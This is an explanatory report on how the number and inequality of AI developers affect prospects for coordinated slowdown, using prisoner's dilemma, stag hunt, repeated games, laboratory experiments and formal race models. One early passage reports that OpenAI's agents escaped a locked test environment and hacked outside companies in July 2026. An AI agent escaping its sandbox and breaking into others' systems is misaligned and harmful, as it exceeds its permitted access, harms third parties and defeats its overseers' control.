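# How the number and asymmetry of AI developers affect prospects for mutual restraint

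## What is mutual restraint, and who would have to practise it?

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence means rival developers all move more slowly or more carefully than each would on its own. The idea draws on economics, which has long studied firms that agree to hold back, and on international relations, with its familiar cases of arms control and environmental treaties. It became a practical matter in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down together.

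### Forms of restraint

A single developer practises restraint when it develops or deploys AI more slowly or more carefully than would best serve its own competitive interest. It can put less computing power and fewer people into making the next model stronger, test a finished model for longer, delay the release, or add safeguards that make the product less useful to some customers. In the extreme case it can pause, which means it stops training stronger models for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of two competing AI firms, represents all these choices as a single speed, which each firm sets between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change at any moment.

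Most of these forms have precedents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and OpenAI paused its own model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes both episodes.

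It is harder to say whether they count as restraint in the strict sense, because that depends on what a developer would have done had it cared only about competing, which outsiders rarely see. A company whose software has just broken into other firms has lawyers and customers to think about, and might well have stopped for selfish reasons. Written commitments help outsiders judge this a little. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models, though Bengio and colleagues add that most such measures remain voluntary.

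### Why a developer may want it from everyone but not from itself alone

A developer that moves fast gets most of the gains from speed but exposes everyone to the danger. Economists express this danger as a hazard, the probability per unit of time of a catastrophe that harms every developer. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years unharmed is about 82% (e^(−0.02 × 10)). In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, the hazard is zero as long as safety research keeps up with the strongest AI model in existence, and above zero once that AI model pulls ahead. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Before any catastrophe, each firm earns more as its own AI models improve and less as its rival's do.

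Under these assumptions, a firm that stops alone loses ground in exchange for at most a temporary reduction in danger. Because the hazard depends on the strongest model, a leader that stops lowers the danger only until its rival catches up, and a firm that is behind doesn't lower it at all unless it was about to overtake the leader. A pause also doesn't end the danger at once, because existing models stay ahead of what safety research can handle until the research catches up. Coinlive reported that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic went further, arguing that a slowdown by one developer could let less cautious ones catch up and leave everyone less safe.

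In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in building the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two opposing objections. A former Microsoft executive replied, "They could just stop," while the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The companies have less of an excuse for waiting if a lone pause would achieve something. But if it would achieve nothing because others would continue, a pause confined to American companies may fail for the same reason.

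### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to sort out such positions. Its basic tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable for that reason, but it need not be good for anyone.

The table below shows the payoffs to two developers, A and B, each of which can restrain itself or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Only the ranking of the numbers matters for now.

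| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

As it stands, this is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

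The payoff for racing alone might be 2 rather than 4, since a developer that does so still risks a catastrophe and may not gain much by coming first. The game is then a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a developer that abandons it drops from 3 to 2, but mutual racing is still one too. The obstacle to mutual restraint is doubt about the other developer. If A believes that B will restrain itself with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2 from racing, whatever B does, so A does better by restraining itself only if p is above two-thirds.

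The game becomes chicken if the payoff from racing while the rival holds back returns to 4 and the payoff from mutual racing falls from 2 to −1. The name comes from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome, so a developer whose rival races does better to hold back and fall behind (0). If the rival holds back, racing is still better (4 against 3). The game has two equilibria in which neither developer randomises, and in each of them one developer races and the other holds back. Each developer prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one racing, but if both race, both get −1.

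### Which game is it?

In all three games, a developer that holds back alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint. Axios called the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat, but that risk also exists in the other two games. The stag hunt is the only one in which a developer would hold back if it were certain that all its rivals were doing so. Anthropic has said publicly that it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). Taken at face value, this is the preference of a stag hunter. But the statement is weak evidence, since a developer that meant to race ahead would also gain by saying this and being believed.

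In a stag hunt, being able to check on one another may be enough for developers, because none of them wants to break away once it is sure the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking alone does little, and someone must also change the payoffs through penalties or the prospect of retaliation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear instability and loss of control over AI systems, so they cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 is better than the 0 for being left behind. Mutual racing would have to be worth less than zero for the game to become chicken. They acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which is a reason to lower the value that far. They also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the losers,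 since rivals could copy or steal its models. That is a reason to lower the 4 for racing while the rival holds back. If only that payoff changes and it drops below the 3 for mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt. If mutual racing also falls below zero, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Formal models reach much the same result. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states see little harm in losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. If they see more harm, the game can become a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If they see still more, both pause out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues judge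 the room for a moratorium to be limited at present but growing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms, likewise, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low and is not an equilibrium when it is high, while in between either racing or holding back can last. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models build a shared disaster into the payoffs by assumption. They still show how much restraint depends on the size of the danger and on the players' estimate of it.

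The answer may also depend on the form of restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. If so, developers might agree fairly easily on longer testing but still fail to agree on slower research.

### Playing more than once

Developers release model after model, watch one another and can respond, and this repeated play can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B both hold back, on the understanding that if either ever speeds up, the other will race from then on. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Holding back for ever yields 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A defector, meaning a developer that speeds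 up while the others hold back, gets 4 once and 2 in every later period, which adds up to 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint yields at least as much as defection when d is ½ or more.

In general, the discount factor d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing. Cutting P from 2 to 1 leaves the single game a prisoner's dilemma, but it lowers the minimum d from ½ to ⅓ because a future of mutual racing becomes a harsher punishment.

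Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. The reasoning for restraint also fails if both sides know which period is the last. Neither has anything to lose by racing in that period, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first. This matters for AI because some developers and governments expect the race to end. A developer that believes its next model will settle the race permanently also believes it is in the last period.

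### The developers

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best models are the strongest in existence or close to it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are behind them in the United States. Europe has Mistral, based in Paris.

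China's developers are more numerous and harder to rank. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others also maintain their own model families. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall afterwards. Estimates of how far they trail the leaders range from four months, in a Mozilla report covered by Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), to possibly nine, in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The list also changes. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered with its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and by the end of that month ranked among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul names seven American and fifteen Chinese companies and refers to dozens in China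 alone.

The number of players depends on what counts as a player. Fudenberg and Koh treat firms as the players, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues treat states as the players, and they justify a two-player game by pointing to the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. The same industry can count as two players, three or more than twenty. Treating a state as one player assumes that its government can make its companies slow down, and the employees who wrote to Washington wanted help with exactly that. People within a company can also disagree. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

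### Number, inequality and views of risk

Three features of this field can vary independently: the number of developers, how unequal they are, and how much danger each one sees and will accept. Inequality here means the distance between the leader, which has the most capable models, and a laggard that is clearly behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) listed who develops AI, and how many do, among the open questions about when competition undermines responsible development. In practice the features tend to change together. Adding the Chinese open-weight developers to a group of three American companies raises the number, widens the gaps and probably brings in other views of risk, so a real case seldom shows which feature caused the outcome.

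Disagreement about the danger can prevent restraint even between two equally strong developers. Suppose A and B differ only in this respect. A thinks the danger is small, so it has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does. B thinks the danger is large, so it has the payoffs of a stag hunt and would match A's restraint. But B can foresee that A will race, and against a racer B gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race, although B would have kept to an agreement and both would have been better off under one.

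## How does restraint change when there are more than two developers?

When another developer joins, each existing developer counts a smaller share of the damage as its own and has one more rival to trust. It also becomes harder to punish a cheat without hurting everyone else. These effects usually work against restraint, though some can reverse, and much depends on whether a single racing developer is enough to endanger everybody.

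### Each developer's share of the harm

Suppose that speeding up gains a developer 3 but causes 4 in harm, shared equally among all frontier developers. A sole developer would bear all 4, which is more than it gains, so it slows down. Two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each bears only 2 of the harm from its own racing, so it comes out 1 ahead by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gains 3 and loses 4 (2 from its own racing and 2 from its rival's), which leaves it at −1 instead of the 0 it would have had under mutual restraint.

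Dividing the harm equally among developers suits some kinds of harm, such as lost profits. If an accident led governments to shut down the industry, the developers would lose their future profits, and the more firms there are to share those profits, the less each has to lose. Equal division doesn't suit a catastrophe that kills people, because death is no smaller a loss to one company's staff when other companies' staff die too. For that kind of harm, it makes more sense to assume that each developer that races imposes a fixed loss of 2 on every developer, including itself. The private gain from racing is then 1 (3 minus 2) however many rivals there are, but the total harm to the others grows with their number.

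| Developers | Total harm of 4 per racer, shared: gain from racing | Shared harm: payoff to each if all race | Harm of 2 to every developer per racer: gain from racing | Fixed harm: payoff to each if all race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | −1 | 1 | −7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | −1 | 1 | −17 |

Adding developers strengthens the temptation to race when harm is shared. When harm is fixed, the temptation stays the same but the result of giving in to it gets worse. Neither version includes harm to people outside the industry, so even a sole developer that slows down out of self-interest may go faster than the public would want.

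In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) finds a more extreme version of the same problem. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work), and the first to deploy wins a prize worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π; if it is unsafe, each player loses D. Each player's expected loss from a catastrophe is (1 − π)D whichever of them deploys first. The loss therefore doesn't affect the choice to go first, and each player wants to do so as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is. A planner acting for both players would count both losses and wait until πV exceeded I + 2(1 − π)D.

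With two players, a 15% risk of catastrophe, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 10 for each player, racing starts when the prize is worth about 1.2, while the planner would wait until it was worth 4.7. Tan argues that the cancellation also holds among more than two players, though the formal model has only two. If so, adding players doesn't change when racing starts, but it widens the gap by raising the prize the planner would wait for. With five players, that prize would be 10.

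The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that when one developer holds back, an equally unsafe rival deploys instead, so holding back removes no danger. But in the example with a gain of 3, each developer that slows down removes the danger its own speed would have added. Real developers are probably somewhere between these two cases, and closer to Tan's when they doubt that anyone else will stop.

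### When everyone has to hold back

In the two-developer stag hunt, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If there are more developers, the payoffs stay the same, and any one developer can spoil restraint for the rest, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above two-thirds. If each rival holds back independently with probability 0.9, that chance is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of rivals.

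| Developers | Chance that all rivals hold back, at 0.9 each | Probability each rival must reach for the chance to be two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

A developer that thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back should therefore hold back when there are two or three developers, but race, by a narrow margin, when there are five. If the rivals can do the same calculation, each will see that the others have reason to race, and its trust in them will fall below 90%.

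The assumption of independence is questionable because an alarming accident or a new law can make many developers slow down at once. Suppose that with probability 0.8 such an event makes all of them hold back, and that otherwise each independently has a 50% chance of holding back. Each rival still holds back 90% of the time, but the chance that nine rivals all do so is now about 0.80, compared with 0.39 under independence. Companies under one government are especially likely to move together, so the seven American and fifteen Chinese companies on Gul's list may behave more like a few blocs than like 22 independent developers.

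Developers also respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simple AI race responded to their opponent's previous behaviour, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyses published data on people in a two-player race of this kind. It reports that the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of an unsafe choice, with 48% of the predictive weight in the statistical model. One defection therefore makes the next more likely, and restraint within a group may collapse completely once it starts to fail. But this dependence does little to get everyone to hold back initially.

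There is little direct evidence on AI races with more than two players. Pham and colleagues had two small language models play 180 races among three, four or five copies of the same model. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, but the effect of group size is hard to isolate because adding a player also changed the payoffs. When everyone played safe, each player earned about 0.33 per round in a group of three but lost 0.2 per round in a group of five. The penalty for unsafe play fell only on the winner, so no player could cause a disaster for the others.

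### How much damage one defector does

The table above assumes that one racing developer ruins restraint for all the rest. Whether it does depends on how individual efforts combine. Safety of this kind is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) treats the amount of a public good available to a community as a function of what each member contributes. In the summation case, the contributions add up. In the weakest-link case, only the smallest counts, as with a sea wall around a low-lying island, where the water comes in at the lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, only the largest counts, as when several countries try to deflect an asteroid and one success is enough.

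If three of four developers hold back fully, scoring 1 each, and the fourth races, scoring 0, the group gets 3 out of a possible 4 under summation, nothing under weakest-link, and the maximum under best-shot.

AI probably involves all three. If the hazard depends on the strongest model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, restraint among equally advanced developers is a weakest-link good, since any one of them can build a stronger model alone. Some dangers are more local, such as thieves stealing a model or a company's own AI agents breaking into other firms' computers. These come closer to summation, because if one of ten similar developers is careless, the other nine still prevent most of the damage. Published safety research is more like a best-shot good, because one team's working method can protect everybody.

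Where dangers add up, a defector that contributes little to the total is therefore tolerable. A defector far behind the leaders is tolerable even in the weakest-link case, at least for a while, because it isn't yet setting the frontier. If the American leaders paused for three months and the Chinese developers, an estimated four to nine months behind, kept up their pace, the frontier would stay where it was, but a year-long pause would end with another developer in front. Distance offers less protection when the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, because a laggard that reaches that level later is as dangerous as the leader was when it got there.

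The three cases also differ in how much incentive developers have to free-ride, or benefit from others' restraint without contributing their own. In the weakest-link case, a developer that contributes less than the others lowers the total to its own level, so nobody gains by free-riding as long as each developer values the safety more than what it gives up. In the best-shot case, everyone would rather wait for someone else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory results that match the theory, with the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. However, the players moved in sequence, which left them less uncertain about what others would do. Much larger groups choosing at the same time have done far worse.

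### Large groups in the laboratory

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on the minimum-effort game that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then learns the lowest effort in the group. The payoff is 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of the player's own effort. Everyone earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and 70 cents if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

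This game is a stag hunt with seven effort levels, and no player has a reason to cheat. Groups of 14 to 16 students still failed at it. Their choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72% had reached the lowest effort. By contrast, 90% of students in fixed pairs, playing for the same payoffs, reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

The size of the groups accounts for much of this. If the only choices were 1 and 7, picking 7 would be better when the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one-half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will pick 7, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other 15, if they choose independently. Crawford suggests the same explanation and adds that such doubts are self-confirming, since players who expect low effort choose low effort themselves.

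Effort also depended on whether students kept the same partner. When the experimenters gave students a new partner every round, effort showed no clear trend, even though each student still played with only one other person. A fixed partner can respond to what a player did last time, so a player can choose high effort to encourage the partner to do the same. Frontier developers are more like fixed partners because they face the same rivals repeatedly.

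In another version, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, and 96% of the students in large groups chose 7, the highest effort, by the fifth round. When the cost was restored, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. If this carries over to AI, making restraint easier could help a large group a great deal, but the group's success under those conditions would be a poor guide to how it behaves once restraint becomes harder again.

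*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined the results of several such experiments and compared the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round. Among 37 pairs, 86% had a minimum of 7. Among 27 groups of three, only 18% did, and 37% had already fallen to 1. None of the ten groups of six had a minimum above 3, and all 14 groups of eight or more were at 1. The big drop comes between two players and three, whereas the table of probabilities above suggests a more gradual decline.

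Weber then asked whether a large group could succeed if it started small. Five control groups of 12 played together from the beginning, and the minimum fell to 1 in all of them. Twelve other groups began as pairs and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of these, the people waiting to join could see the group's results so far, and everyone knew that they could. Three of the nine kept the minimum at 7 as they grew to 12 members, which no group of that size had done before, and two more kept it at 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size. In three others, it had fallen to 1 by the time the last member joined.

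In the remaining three groups, the newcomers had not seen the results, and the minimum was 1 by the time each group had eight members. So shared knowledge of a good record helped more than slow growth alone. The evidence is only moderately strong because there were so few groups. Treating each group as one observation, Weber found that groups with a visible history did better than the controls at a significance level of only about 10%. Entry was also risky in itself, since 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum across all the growing groups came just as the group got larger.

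The laboratory results may not carry over to an AI agreement that begins with two or three developers and admits others once they have watched it work. In the laboratory, people who had not yet joined waited for a fixed payment and could do no harm, whereas developers outside an agreement keep building models. If any of them is at the frontier, it already sets the minimum level of restraint, and the small group's good record protects nobody. Starting small makes more sense when the outsiders are well behind, or when each developer adds to the total risk, so that a few careful ones do some good by themselves.

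Unlike these students, real developers can also talk to one another and sign agreements. That should help, although Weber notes that large groups still struggled to coordinate in experiments that allowed communication. But the game leaves out the temptation to cheat, which real developers may well feel, so in that respect it makes restraint look too easy.

### Punishing a defector

When developers are tempted to defect, restraint depends on what happens to a defector. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the threat of a later race can give both firms a reason to hold back now. Retaliation works well between two developers because it harms only the defector, and it also benefits the developer that retaliates. In the earlier example, each developer that races gains 3 and causes a total harm of 4, shared equally. If one of two developers defects, the other's payoff is −2. By racing too, the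 other raises its own payoff to −1 and lowers the defector's from 1 to −1.

If one of five developers defects, the other four each get a payoff of only −0.8. If those four resume racing, all five end up at −1. Retaliating cuts the defector's payoff from 2.2 to −1, but it also leaves the four compliers worse off. With ten developers, each complier falls from −0.4 to −1. If the harm per developer is instead fixed at 2, retaliating hurts compliers much more, taking each of the four in a group of five from −2 to −7.

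The threat to race if one developer defects is credible, because any single developer in this example gains by racing whatever the others do. As a group, however, the compliers would do better to tolerate the defector, so the threat is less of a deterrent to a developer that expects them to realise this. When harm is shared, a second defector among five would reduce the remaining three developers' payoffs to −1.6, and they would then prefer a general race.

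Governments avoid some of this trouble in trade, because a country can put tariffs on one partner that breaks a deal and keep trading freely with the rest. The AI equivalent would be denying a defector chips, cloud services or customers. Punishment aimed at individuals seems to work in large groups. In laboratory games where members could pay to fine free-riders, large groups contributed no less than small ones, though contributions fell when members had trouble monitoring one another.

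Targeted retaliation requires knowing who cheated, which is harder with more than two developers. If two developers have promised to slow down and the frontier jumps forward anonymously, say through a leaked model, the one that kept its promise knows who broke it. With three developers, it has two suspects. False alarms also become more likely as the group grows. Suppose monitoring wrongly flags each honest developer 5% of the time in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is then about 10% for a pair of honest developers and about 40% for a group of ten. If each alarm sets off a general race, restraint among ten will not last long even if nobody cheats.

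In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of people or language models guessed numbers to reach a common target, seeing only how the group as a whole was doing. Larger groups did worse, and the effect was often stronger for the language models. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, and more did so in larger groups, which left the others with fewer changes to adjust to. The language models kept changing their guesses even when they were close to the target. Guessing numbers is very different from an AI race, but the result suggests that a large group may need members that don't react to every bad sign. However, that patience also gives a real defector more time.

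### When more developers help

Having more developers can make restraint easier to sustain if each has more to lose from a breakdown. In the fixed-harm version of the example, a developer always gains 1 by cheating, but it loses far more in the race that follows when there are ten developers (−17) than when there are two (−1). If a defection reliably sets off a permanent race, the weight that a developer must give to the future for restraint to pay falls from one-half with two developers to one-eighteenth with ten. When the harm is shared, the required weight instead rises from one-half to about 0.72. Whether more developers help or hinder restraint therefore depends on whether the harm to each shrinks as others arrive. The favourable result also requires compliant developers to carry out their threat to race, even though doing so would greatly harm them too.

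Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion for public goods in general. If the total amount of the good stays the same as the group grows, members can sustain cooperation even when they care very little about the future. Each member's share of the bill shrinks, so there is less to save by cheating. Developers could split the bill for an inspection agency this way, but they can't split the burden of slowing down, because every developer that pauses gives up its own progress, however many others pause with it.

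Small fixed costs can also undo the result. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, studied firms that lobby together for a tariff and found that cooperation must break down in large groups if each firm has to pay a little to take part. Cooperation can survive in a variant where members value the good directly. In Wang and Zudenkova's (2014) model, members are sometimes unable to contribute. Adding members can strengthen the incentive to cooperate while the group is fairly small, but free-riding outweighs this effect as the group grows.

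Having more developers has a simpler benefit for best-shot goods, which need only one developer to succeed. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of solving some safety problem and publishing the answer, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one developer and 65% with ten. Adding developers has the opposite effect on unanimous restraint, which fails if any one of them defects.

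A large group can also maintain restraint if each member knows that its own choice is decisive. Among five developers with shared harm, one that defects while the others hold back gets 2.2. If its departure ended the agreement at once, it would get −1, compared with 0 for staying in, and the same would be true in a group of fifty. Developers could try to create this situation by signing one after another, on terms that bind nobody until all have signed. The last developer then knows that its signature decides whether restraint begins. It therefore has a much better reason to agree than a student in a group of 16 had to choose 7, because the student could ruin the result alone but could not secure it.

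The agreement is weaker once it has taken effect. If one of the five developers then leaves, the other four have a payoff of −0.8 if they continue without it and −1 if they let the agreement lapse. This gives them a reason to continue, and a developer that foresees this no longer believes that the agreement depends on its own choice to stay.

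## What do models of AI races predict when a developer is added?

Most formal models of AI races predict that adding a developer makes a catastrophe more likely, though for different reasons. In several models, changing one assumption weakens or reverses this prediction. The earlier examples in this report let developers choose only between racing and holding back. In most of the formal models, developers choose how much safety to give up or how fast to go, so a newcomer can also change how the existing developers behave.

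### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI causes a disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the chance is 30%.

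μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions. When μ is 10, dropping them all makes up for only a tenth of that gap. Enmity (e) measures how much teams mind losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

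Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Per unit of safety given up, the gain (se/μ) equals the expected loss (1/n) at s = μ/(en). Adding a team doesn't change the gain at a given s, but it reduces the expected loss because each team is less likely to win, so teams choose less safety.

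Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster when μ is low | Probability of disaster when μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n] |

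When teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. Extra teams increase that risk because the runner-up is then likely to be closer in capability. The next table compares races between two teams and five, first when teams are hostile and capability matters little, and then when they are less hostile and capability matters a lot.

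| What teams know | Two teams (e = 1, μ = 1) | Five teams (e = 1, μ = 1) | Two teams (e = 0.5, μ = 6) | Five teams (e = 0.5, μ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the danger can fall as teams join. A team takes risks if its capability is below en − e + 1. With e = 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so additional rivals make weak teams more reckless. But the most capable team wins, so the winner is reckless only if every team is below the threshold. With μ = 6, the chance of that is about 6% for two teams and 3% for five. Even then, the winner is probably close to the threshold and takes less risk than the others would have.

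This exception requires capability to matter much more than cutting corners. With μ at 1 instead of 6 and enmity still at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72%. Enmity also affects the risk. With μ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and no information, two teams take full precautions without any agreement, while five teams have a 60% chance of disaster.

In this model, the losing teams are harmless, but real frontier developers release products throughout the race, and any of them could have a serious accident.

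### When the most reckless developer sets the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, every player ends up with a working technology and competes with it. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up strength without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless.

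In Polborn's model, several levels of recklessness can be stable, and the highest possible level is always one of them. As long as winning is worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe, the safest stable level is least safe with two players and becomes safer, or stays the same, as others join. A small increase in strength is less likely to beat many rivals than one, so players gain less from recklessness. The harm they risk hardly changes because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die."

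In one of Polborn's examples, the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and small differences in strength nearly decide the contest. The lowest risk of catastrophe at which no player would gain by becoming more reckless is about 42% with two players, 40% with three and 38% with five. A simpler formula in the paper gives a steeper fall, to 32% with five players, but it rules out only gains from very small increases in recklessness.

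The improvement is modest and easily lost. It depends on newcomers being no keener to win than the existing players, because the keenest player alone determines how safe the group can be. If a third player values winning twice as much as the first two, the lowest risk the group can achieve rises from 42% to about 56%. The group must also settle on the safest of its equilibria. The large groups of students in the minimum-effort experiments nearly always failed at the same task, even though they had no temptation to cheat.

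### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra competitors raise the danger. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring a catastrophe.

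When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This can be rational. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI is then worth −5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40), so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, a firm that stays out can expect −12, so it does better by racing and winning. Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work: firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate."

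In Tan's model, this happens with only two players. In the earlier example with a 15% risk, they start racing when deploying is still worth −1.5 to the winner. The firms in the 2026 model can spend on safety but Tan's players can't, which may be why a small number of those firms can still expect to gain from AGI.

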